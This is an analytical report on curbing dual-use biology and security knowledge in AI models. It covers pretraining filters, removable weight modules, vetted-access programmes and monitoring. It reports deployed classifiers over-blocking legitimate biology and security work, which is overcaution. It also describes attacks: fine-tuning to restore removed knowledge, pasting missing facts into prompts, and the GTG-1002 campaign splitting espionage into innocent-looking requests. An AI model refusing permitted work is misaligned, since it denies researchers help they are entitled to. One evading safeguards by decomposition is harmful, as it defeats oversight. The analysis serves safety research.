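O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without dual-use biology. Their filter has two stages:

1. A keyword list picks out suspicious documents. A language model compiled the list from 24,453 scientific documents related to WMDP's biology questions. Any document with fewer than two of the keywords stays in the training data.
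2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it considers likely to be hazardous.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two keywords. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak version filters the main phase the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that contained keywords but had been approved by the classifier, so the models still trained on about as much science.

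When such a filter is set to catch nearly all hazardous documents, much of what it removes is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier achieves 44% precision at 98% recall, which means that more than half of the documents it flags are not hazardous.

When the filtered models had to answer WMDP's biology questions without seeing the options, they did no better than chance. They did somewhat better when they could see the options, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Even so, the models seem to have lost little else. O'Brien and colleagues describe the effects on general performance as minor and found no loss in subjects unrelated to biology. They scored ordinary questions on biology, virology and medical genetics separately, and their claim of no loss does not extend to biology.

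Those exam questions are also a fairly weak test of filtering. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly, so its expertise was limited. Filtering can't remove specialist knowledge that the original model lacked, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a working virologist would lose if a much more capable model were filtered.

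The result counts against the strongest version of the claim that harmful knowledge can be rebuilt from harmless parts. The filtered models kept most of their exam-level biology knowledge but did not reconstruct the hazardous answers from it. However, they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and a larger model allowed to reason first might do better.

Filtering was also much harder to undo than unlearning. Attackers who have a model's weights can train it further on hazardous text, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still scored low after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words). Training on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison.

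They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think collecting good training material would be harder, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. This is plausible for knowledge that only experts can identify, but less reassuring for published papers, which remain available after a developer filters them out of the training data.

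### How finely a filter can cut

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored each training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

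At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless tests, including chemistry and biology questions they selected for their closeness to the hazardous material. When they made the filter too aggressive, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology, so the harm was again mostly to knowledge close to what was restricted. The developer could avoid this harm only by leaving more hazardous text in the training data.

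Chen and colleagues also had trouble telling a model what to remove. Of their classifiers, a large model with written instructions was the best at sorting artificial test documents. But when they used it to recheck the documents a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suggest the definition of harm may be too subtle for simple instructions.

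Removing passages instead of whole documents can preserve more harmless material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject and biology for a legitimate one close to it. Their classifier labels individual tokens. In one version, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them.

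Rathi and Radford varied how strictly they filtered tokens and documents for models with 521 million parameters. When both methods worsened predictions of medical text equally, filtering tokens worsened predictions of biology text less. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation when medical tokens were replaced, compared with about 1/30 when documents were filtered. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology questions.

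Medicine relies heavily on biology, so this experiment resembles removing a conclusion but leaving many of its components. The filtered models didn't work medicine out from biology, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. But much of medicine consists of facts that nobody could deduce from biology, such as which treatment did best in a trial. Filtering is most likely to succeed with this kind of knowledge because it can't be assembled from harmless parts, so the result may not carry over to a restricted conclusion that follows from a few well-known facts.

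Some developers already filter their training data. OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material when it trained an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies avoid revealing training details, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what legitimate users have lost.

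### Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt

A model can use information it has never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". In their toy example, a model has no concept of a tiger, but a user could tell it that a tiger is a big, striped cat. The model already understands those three words, so it can reason about tigers for the rest of the conversation. The user could even give the animal an invented name.

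Better unlearning would not solve this problem, because even perfect unlearning could at best produce a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, and a description in the prompt gives that model the ability too. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep screening users' prompts, which is difficult when a harmless fact can be all a model still needs to infer something dangerous.

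They argue the point in their paper but do not test it. O'Brien and colleagues later tested it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstracts.

This shows that a filtered model can still find an answer in a text it is given, but not that it can reason like an expert. Someone who has the right abstract already has the answer, so the model adds little except convenience. It would be more worrying if a filtered model could combine several passages into a conclusion that none of them contains. The test did not measure that, though the small models Hu and colleagues studied were good at combining two facts in a prompt. The user may not need to find the passages, because many systems can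 search the web.

O'Brien and colleagues found a partial remedy in circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes hazardous content. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. But the scrambling happens no matter who supplies the passage. A researcher who pasted in the same abstract and asked for an explanation would presumably get a poor answer too, so the model would lose some of the usefulness that careful filtering preserves.

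It also failed against attackers who both trained the model further and supplied the passages, as did every other defence in the study. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien warns that companies may be treating filtering as more robust than it is, and expects even aggressive filtering to become inadequate as models improve.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another drawback of filtering, even when it works perfectly, is that every user gets a model without the filtered knowledge. A developer who wants a version with that knowledge for a vaccine laboratory has to train a second model. An alternative is to let the model learn the dual-use material but store it in weights that the developer can later delete.

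In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They reserved a small group of weights in each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those weights. For a tenth of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The rest of the text trained the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

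They compared this model with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Deleting the reserved weights made the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. On the three neighbouring subjects, it did better than the model trained with the strict filter but worse than the one trained with the weak filter. Learning general knowledge took about 5% more computation than it does in ordinary training.

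Even the weak filter made the model worse at neighbouring subjects. It left every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment in the training data, yet the model predicted those articles less well than a model trained on everything. Biology articles evidently help a model learn about medicine, and a filter with perfect labels would still cause this loss.

Reserving weights does help when the labels are wrong. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove Spanish, but deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too. When a fifth of the Spanish (about 144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens.

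The removal was also hard to reverse. After deleting the biology weights, Shilov and colleagues had to train the Wikipedia model on 92 million tokens of biology text to restore its original biology performance, compared with 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU.

### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this approach to several subjects at once. The research company AE Studio developed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, in collaboration with Anthropic. It works as follows:

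1. Before training, the developer adds several small groups of neurons, called modules, to every layer. Each module corresponds to one category of dual-use knowledge.
2. On general text, the model trains its general weights as usual. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also active, so that switching modules on later doesn't disrupt the model's general abilities.
3. On text from a dual-use category, such as virology, the model uses its general weights and the virology module together to make predictions. The module learns from the text while the general weights stay frozen.
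4. After training, the developer keeps or deletes each module.

With four categories that can each be on or off, one training run gives 16 possible configurations. Filtering would need 16 runs to produce them all. Roland and colleagues mostly tested the configuration with no modules and the four with a single module each.

The experiments did not follow step 3 strictly. Dual-use text also updated the general weights in about 30% of batches in the first experiment and 50% in the second. This makes the model better at the dual-use subject when the module is on, but some of what it learns from virology papers ends up outside the virology module.

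The first test used 2 million children's stories sorted into 48 topics, four of them removable. Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.77 means a model predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did after 77% of its training.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
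| Filtering, one model per configuration | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adaptation, one add-on per topic | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering, while further training reversed nearly all the effect of unlearning. Scores for the removed topics are high even under filtering because a story about aliens uses much the same language as any other children's story, so a model can predict most of its words without knowing anything about the topic.

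In the second test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The removable categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM again roughly matched filtering and nearly matched the ordinary model on general text. It used a fifth of the computation that filtering needed for the five configurations.

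Low-rank adaptation, with one removable add-on for each dual-use subject, did about as well as GRAM in this test. However, several GRAM modules could be switched on together without harm, whereas combining the add-ons generally made them worse. GRAM also did better when only half the training text had labels. It scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, while filtering and low-rank adaptation both scored 0.85. Real training data are poorly labelled, so this may be GRAM's most useful result.

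The third test repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only the virology module switched on. GRAM performed much like filtering at every size, and both fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects as the models grew. The trend is encouraging, but the results for the two largest sizes each come from a single training run.

The evidence of resistance to attack is weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. In the second and third tests, Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens for each removed category, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million. Roland's team expects an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge, as would also happen with filtered models.

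These scores measure how well a model predicts text, which is only an indirect sign of whether it can help someone carry out a task. Nobody has tested GRAM on a model as large as the leading commercial ones, or studied how it interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and states that none of the company's production models uses the method.

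Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible by any method when restricted and permitted capabilities overlap heavily. Their experiments don't show how close virology comes to this limit. The score for general text averages over web pages, code and papers on many subjects, so a loss confined to ordinary biology would hardly change it.

### What stays in the general weights

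Removable modules let a developer remove components for some users and keep them for others. In the earlier example with 100 tasks, removing components C and D blocks every known derivation of the restricted conclusion R but loses 26 tasks. Suppose a developer could put C and D in separate modules, and that vetted users perform half of those 26 tasks. The developer can leave the modules on for these users and delete them for everyone else, which reduces the loss to 13 tasks. The developer can also give someone C without D.

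The remaining 13 tasks belong to legitimate users without vetted access, for whom the model is no better than a filtered one. These users may lose a lot if each module covers a whole subject, as in Roland and colleagues' experiments. The virology module in those experiments was trained on virology papers in general, not just dangerous ones, so deleting it also removes knowledge that a student with an ordinary question would need.

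Modules can't stop users from combining the knowledge that remains in the general weights. Components A, B and E remain there because too many people need them. If A and B turn out to imply R as well, any user can ask for both and put them together, even with every module deleted. The developer could move B into a module, but then everyone who needs it for its 25 ordinary tasks would have to apply for vetted access. If every component of some derivation is indispensable, blocking that derivation requires moving at least one of them into a module and vetting most of the model's users.

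The developer must also choose the categories before training begins. If someone discovers a new derivation afterwards, the developer can't easily move its components into a module, because training has already spread them through the model's general weights. Retraining a large model to correct this would be very expensive.

Supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt can weaken these methods too. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is, and the same presumably applies to GRAM. If a model lacks the module for C, a user can look C up and paste it into the conversation, and the general weights will supply the other components and much of the skill needed to combine them. Deleting a module therefore protects best when its contents are too extensive to fit in a prompt, as years of specialist experience might be, and least when the missing component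 is a single published fact.

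## Observations of how deployed systems treat legitimate requests

Anthropic leaves dual-use knowledge in its commercial models and uses classifiers, rather than removable modules, to restrict access to it. When it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, these classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology. A less capable model in Anthropic's Opus series usually answered the blocked questions instead, which the company calls a fallback.

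According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and beneficial work in biology is often hard to tell from harmful work. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom. Blocking nearly everything in biology let Anthropic release the model for other uses weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for better classifiers.

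### What counts as a mistake

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all users and subjects and does not separate harmless requests from harmful ones. It was low because most people were not asking about biology or computer security. A biologist who used the model for work would presumably have triggered the safeguards in nearly every session.

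In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train its biology classifier, describing the permitted uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms, test results or biology they were studying. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still caused fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

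Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, reports that the classifiers fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August figure covers all biology fallbacks. If the August figure is right, the requests that remained blocked, including professional research, made up at most about 15% of the original fallbacks. Professional biologists therefore accounted for a small share of those fallbacks, even though they gained the least from the update.

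Anthropic's definition of a false positive also leaves out these biologists. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a document about the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The classifier is intended to block virology, so a vaccine researcher's blocked question does not count as a false positive. The false-positive rate could fall to zero while every virologist still got the weaker model. Anthropic's percentages therefore do not measure the utility loss that matters most to the claim about harmless parts.

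Anthropic also deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier that blocks more broadly is less likely to miss harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5.1's classifiers make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

The figures for computer security are also hard to interpret. Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new security classifier and acknowledged that the classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of this drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities.

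For example, suppose 40 of every 100 interventions had blocked searches for vulnerabilities. Permitting those searches would remove those 40, and a more accurate classifier would have to remove only 20 more to reach a 60% reduction. Legitimate users would benefit from both changes, but the first 40 would come from accepting more risk rather than from better distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

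Comparing the same model under two levels of safeguards gives a cleaner measurement of their effect. Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the safeguards caused the whole difference, they prevented Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise complete. When the safeguards blocked a security task, an Opus model attempted it instead, and without this fallback the loss would have been larger.

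The difference is sometimes smaller. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the version available in November, the vetted model scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and the public one scored 74.6%. In September, Anthropic gave a standard error of about 4 points for each model on that test, so the 0.7-point difference may be due to chance.

How much a user loses in a fallback depends on how good the second model is. On the same scientific test in September, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5, which takes over blocked biology questions, scored 29.0%. The test does not isolate biology, but the gap suggests that a biologist who gets the fallback loses a lot compared with, say, an astronomer who does not.

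Reports from outside the companies describe similar problems but don't give refusal figures. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*, standard protections can block malware analysis, responses to attacks, and checks that a repair works.

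Complaints cannot show how often legitimate work is blocked, because people who get good answers have no reason to complain. The weakness of the companies' figures is that each company chooses the test requests and decides which are legitimate. In a better test, biologists and security researchers would collect requests from their own work, and an outside group would run them on several companies' models.

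If harmless and harmful biology were inseparable, the better rules in the August update could not have restored so many harmless answers without also letting through many harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, though its announcement gives no rate for the requests the classifier misses. A crude boundary therefore probably caused much of the original loss. The loss in professional virology and toxicology may be harder to avoid, because a vaccine designer and a weapon maker can ask exactly the same question.

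### Limiting the detail of an answer

When the question is the same, a developer can still choose how much of the answer to give. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the training. Safe-completion training judges the model's answer instead of the user's request, in two stages:

1. The model learns from examples to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies before it answers.
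2. The model then practises on many requests and receives a reward for each answer. Unsafe content lowers the reward in proportion to its severity. Helpfulness raises it, whether the model does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by suggesting a safer alternative.

A simple version of such a reward would multiply a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, each between 0 and 1. Complete instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1. A general explanation that omits the operational details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.6, so training would favor this kind of answer.

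OpenAI tested safe completion in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3. Safe-completion models were safer on dual-use requests, had less severe failures when they did fail, and gave substantially more helpful answers. Human and automated graders consistently preferred them. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Even so, a grader can prefer a partial answer to a refusal when neither would let a professional finish the job.

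*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that refuses the same requests but adds an explanation and other options. This is more pleasant for legitimate users, and one of the options may be all they need, but they still do not get the component they asked for.

A cut that withholds only details can lose far fewer permitted tasks. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 permitted tasks needed component A, and the restricted conclusion R followed from {A, B, C} and {A, D, E}. Suppose 34 of the 40 tasks need only a general account of A and the other six need exact figures. If both derivations also need the exact figures, withholding them blocks R and loses six tasks, compared with 15 for the best cut that removed whole components. A component may therefore be indispensable in general form even though few people need its details.

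Giving only a general answer fails when that answer is enough to reach R. An expert may need to know only that an approach works, and can then work out the details alone. The same answer may be useless to a beginner, so its safety depends partly on the reader. Several general answers together may also narrow down a detail that none of them contains, and a reward that scores each answer separately does not account for this.

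The six tasks that lose out are also likely to be professional. A student can learn from a general account of a software flaw, but someone checking a repair has to reproduce the flaw exactly. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". To reduce this friction, it gives vetted institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which suggests that these researchers were missing the details.

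### Judging who is asking

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues for this kind of remedy. Some requests are harmless from one person and harmful from another, and their text does not reveal which person is asking. Users can describe themselves and their purpose, but an attacker can make up a convincing description. A system that relies on text alone must therefore refuse some legitimate users, help some attackers, or both. A verified identity, employer or professional certificate might supply the missing information.

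Wybitul proposes a scheme with four parts:

1. Experts sort a field's knowledge into categories according to risk. In biology, basic knowledge might be open to everyone, while gene-editing protocols and certain facts about viruses might not.
2. The developer chooses a check for each restricted category. A moderate-risk category might require proof of identity, which costs less than $2 per user, and a high-risk one might require a biosafety certificate.
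3. As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and names the check that the user would have to pass. When it is unsure of the category, it can instead log the exchange and hold the answer for review.

The experts would rate each component separately by how often it is used harmlessly and how often harmfully, so the scheme can be much finer than a rule about a whole subject. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent because its lists cover both controlled chemicals and their precursors.

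The third part is the hardest technically. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would be impractical, so Wybitul suggests putting each category in its own section of one model, much like a removable module, and checking the user's credentials whenever that section becomes active. Nobody had tested this approach for that purpose. Ordinary classifiers are easier to add, but developers often make them smaller than the main model for speed, and attackers can exploit what the smaller model doesn't understand.

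The scheme is most convincing when it covers only requests that the developer would otherwise refuse. Legitimate users can then complete a check instead of accepting the refusal, and safety need not suffer if the check stops nearly all attackers. This assumes that the developer does not start refusing more requests because the check exists, and that the check is available when the refusals begin. Biologists had no such way to get access to Fable 5's full abilities at launch. In late August, Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in an access programme for them.

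Requiring checks for answers that everyone can currently get would make components harder to collect, but it would place a greater burden on legitimate users, since everyone who needs those answers would have to pass a check. Wybitul estimates from data on how people use Anthropic's models that even a crude rule covering all questions about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, one set of classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5%. Both figures are averages, and a virologist might need approval for nearly every query.

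Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of indispensable components. As with removable modules, blocking it would require vetting a great many people. But legitimate users could at least get a restricted component by passing the checks, which would be impossible if the component were deleted.

Credentials also reveal less about purpose than the argument requires. A biosafety certificate is evidence that someone can handle dangerous material responsibly, but not of why they are making a particular request. The paper's title overstates what verification can do, although knowing who is asking is still much better than knowing nothing.

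### Vetted access in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes like this. Anthropic releases one model under two names, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users, and kept this arrangement for version 5.2. Because the two differ only in their safeguards, the company can widen access without training another model.

Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* announced two tiers in August. Blue is the recommended starting point for most defenders, and Red is for more advanced work. The table sets out the main programmes. In it, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and an exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a weakness.

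| Programme | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security teams, with a separate application for each organisation | Penetration testing and similar work, and advanced security capabilities on Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models | Monitoring continues |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Mythos models with safeguards meant for professional research and development | All other safeguards remain |
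| Daybreak Blue | Defenders with authorised work | General models with safeguards adjusted for defence | Some work on exploits remains blocked |
| Daybreak Red | Approved users doing more advanced security work | Vulnerability research, exploit validation and specialist models | Limits on requests that could severely harm essential services |
| OpenAI's life-science programme | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Weapons-related answers remain blocked |

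These programmes are coarser than Wybitul's scheme. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, Anthropic approves an organisation for the uses described in its application. Basic penetration testing and bug bounty research are then no longer blocked by default. The approval covers only one organisation's account, so a team that works through several must apply for each. Anthropic does not seem to check each employee's credentials against each category of answer.

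Approval may also restore only part of what a professional needs. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic would extend its security programme to sorting and validating vulnerabilities, so even vetted organisations had previously faced limits on that work. OpenAI's tiers are more sharply divided. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports on a test by OpenAI in which the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, refused every task even with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist version for Red-tier users, completed 95% of the same tasks.

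OpenAI probably intended the refusals, since the tasks involved exploits and it reserves much of that work for Red. But the result shows how much the help a legitimate researcher gets can depend on the tier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the specialist model as a tool for finding and validating exploitable flaws within limits the researcher sets. When it was released in November, only select Red customers could use it, though OpenAI planned to give all approved Red customers access over the following weeks.

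Few figures are available on how many people use these access programmes. OpenAI counts "thousands" of security professionals in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, an earlier access programme for defenders, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. These figures cover only those admitted. Estimating how many legitimate users still lack access would also require knowing how many were turned down and how many never applied.

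### Who is left out

Students and small laboratories are likely to find these programmes hardest to enter. Institutions apply to OpenAI's life-science programme through their account representatives, which students and laboratories without a service agreement do not have. Under Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists, the head of a laboratory can add other researchers once Anthropic has verified the head. That plan did not unlock Fable for biology, but an access programme could partly solve the problem by admitting students in the same way, with a supervisor taking responsibility for them.

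Scientists outside the United States face another obstacle. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and was coordinating with the US government to add more at home and abroad. Anthropic had earlier restored Mythos 5, the previous model, to a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls. A laboratory in a poorer country may therefore meet every scientific requirement and still have to wait for Anthropic and the US government to agree on access. Wybitul suggests temporary manual approval for people who cannot obtain the usual certificates, but this would help only if governments allowed it.

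Subsidies make access cheaper for those who are eligible, but they don't help researchers whom the rules exclude. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services in the United States and elsewhere. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for open-source security.

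Companies can also reach more people by offering a narrower service. Claude Security uses a Mythos model to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. The customer can't ask the model for anything else. This works well for a common, clearly defined task but is much less useful for research, where the questions are hard to predict.

The companies' power over access is itself a concern. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in security now depends partly on who gets the best models, which the AI companies help decide. A firm they turn down may lose business to one they accept, even if both do equally legitimate work.

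The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. These attackers do not have to apply for access. The restrictions hurt defenders and barely slow attackers if open-weight models are nearly as capable, but they may still give defenders valuable time if those models are much weaker. The complaint is therefore strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, and developers could reasonably relax the restrictions on those tasks first.

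### Privacy and misuse by approved users

Vetted access links a person's identity to requests that may be commercially or politically sensitive. A drug company's questions could reveal an unpublished discovery, and a security firm's could reveal a client's weaknesses. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's infrastructure instead, while automated monitoring continues.

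The new system improves privacy but may make it harder to catch a dishonest customer. By default, the customer carries out any human review. This is sensible when one employee misbehaves and the employer wants to know. It offers less protection if the organisation's leaders are involved, because they would be reviewing themselves.

OpenAI's precautions for GPT-6 Cyber include additional identity and account-security requirements. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that requests sent by customers' software must come from approved networks by default, and that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do. Network restrictions mainly stop outsiders who have stolen an account. An employee on the approved network already meets them, so the check on behaviour matters more.

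Even very reliable vetting leaves some risk when a programme is large. Suppose one approved user in 10,000 intends serious harm. With 5,000 users, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of them does. With 500,000, the expected number of such users is 50. Admitting more students, small laboratories and foreign researchers therefore reduces the loss to legitimate users but makes it more likely that somebody dangerous gets in, even if the new users are as trustworthy as the old ones.

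The danger also depends on what each approved user can access. A programme that gives everyone all the restricted components needs to be much more selective than one that gives each user only what their work requires. Access can be divided by field, since a toxicologist seldom needs help with software exploits. Dividing it within a field is harder, because a virologist developing a vaccine may need the same components that the developer wants to keep apart.

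## Monitoring a series of requests instead of each one alone

A developer who can't keep components apart can still notice when the same user collects them. By monitoring a series of requests, the developer can leave every component available and intervene only when several requests together suggest a harmful purpose.

In the earlier example with 100 tasks, the best cut lost 26. A monitor could instead let users have any component and step in only when one user was about to complete a derivation, such as {A, B, C}. Someone who needed only C would be unaffected, but people whose legitimate work requires every component of some derivation would still be blocked. To spare them, the monitor would need evidence of their purpose beyond the list of components they had requested.

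### Building up a judgement of purpose

A monitor can record the current conversation, an account's whole history, or links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or a group of similar requests. A longer record lets the monitor combine pieces of evidence that would each be too weak alone.

Suppose that 10 accounts in 1,000,000 are malicious, so the odds are about 100,000 to 1 that any given account is innocent. Suppose also that malicious users are ten times as likely as innocent ones to make a certain kind of request. One such request reduces the odds of innocence to 10,000 to 1, which is no reason to suspect anyone. Five different requests, each equally telling and independent of the others, bring the odds to about even.

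Unlike the leakage bound, which adds up the information that several answers give about a restricted conclusion, this calculation adds up the evidence that several requests give about the person making them. Dependence is a problem here too, because a virologist who asks one question about a pathogen will probably ask many more, so the fifth question adds little evidence to the first. And if virologists ask such questions as often as attackers do, the questions are no help in telling the two apart. A monitor that ignores both this dependence and how often virologists ask such questions will rate them as more suspicious the longer they do legitimate work.

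Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue that monitors should keep a record of what users have obtained, separate from what they say they want, because anyone can invent an innocent purpose. This makes the record harder to falsify, but evidence of purpose then has to come from elsewhere, such as an identity check or a person who reads the history.

BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that OpenAI considers some requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, a grey zone because they could be innocent or abusive depending on context. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging each exchange alone. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations, including the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time.

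### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports a case in which monitoring over time worked, though late. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It gave the model the work in pieces that each looked legitimate.

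Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. At its peak, the attack made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for computer security and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The investigation confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so the monitoring did not prevent all the harm.

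Outsiders can't check the report's details, so they have reason to treat them with caution. The report names no victims and includes no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other security teams could search for in their own records. The estimate that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work comes only from Anthropic's analysis. The report also omits the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. It doesn't include the number of innocent accounts that the same monitoring flagged.

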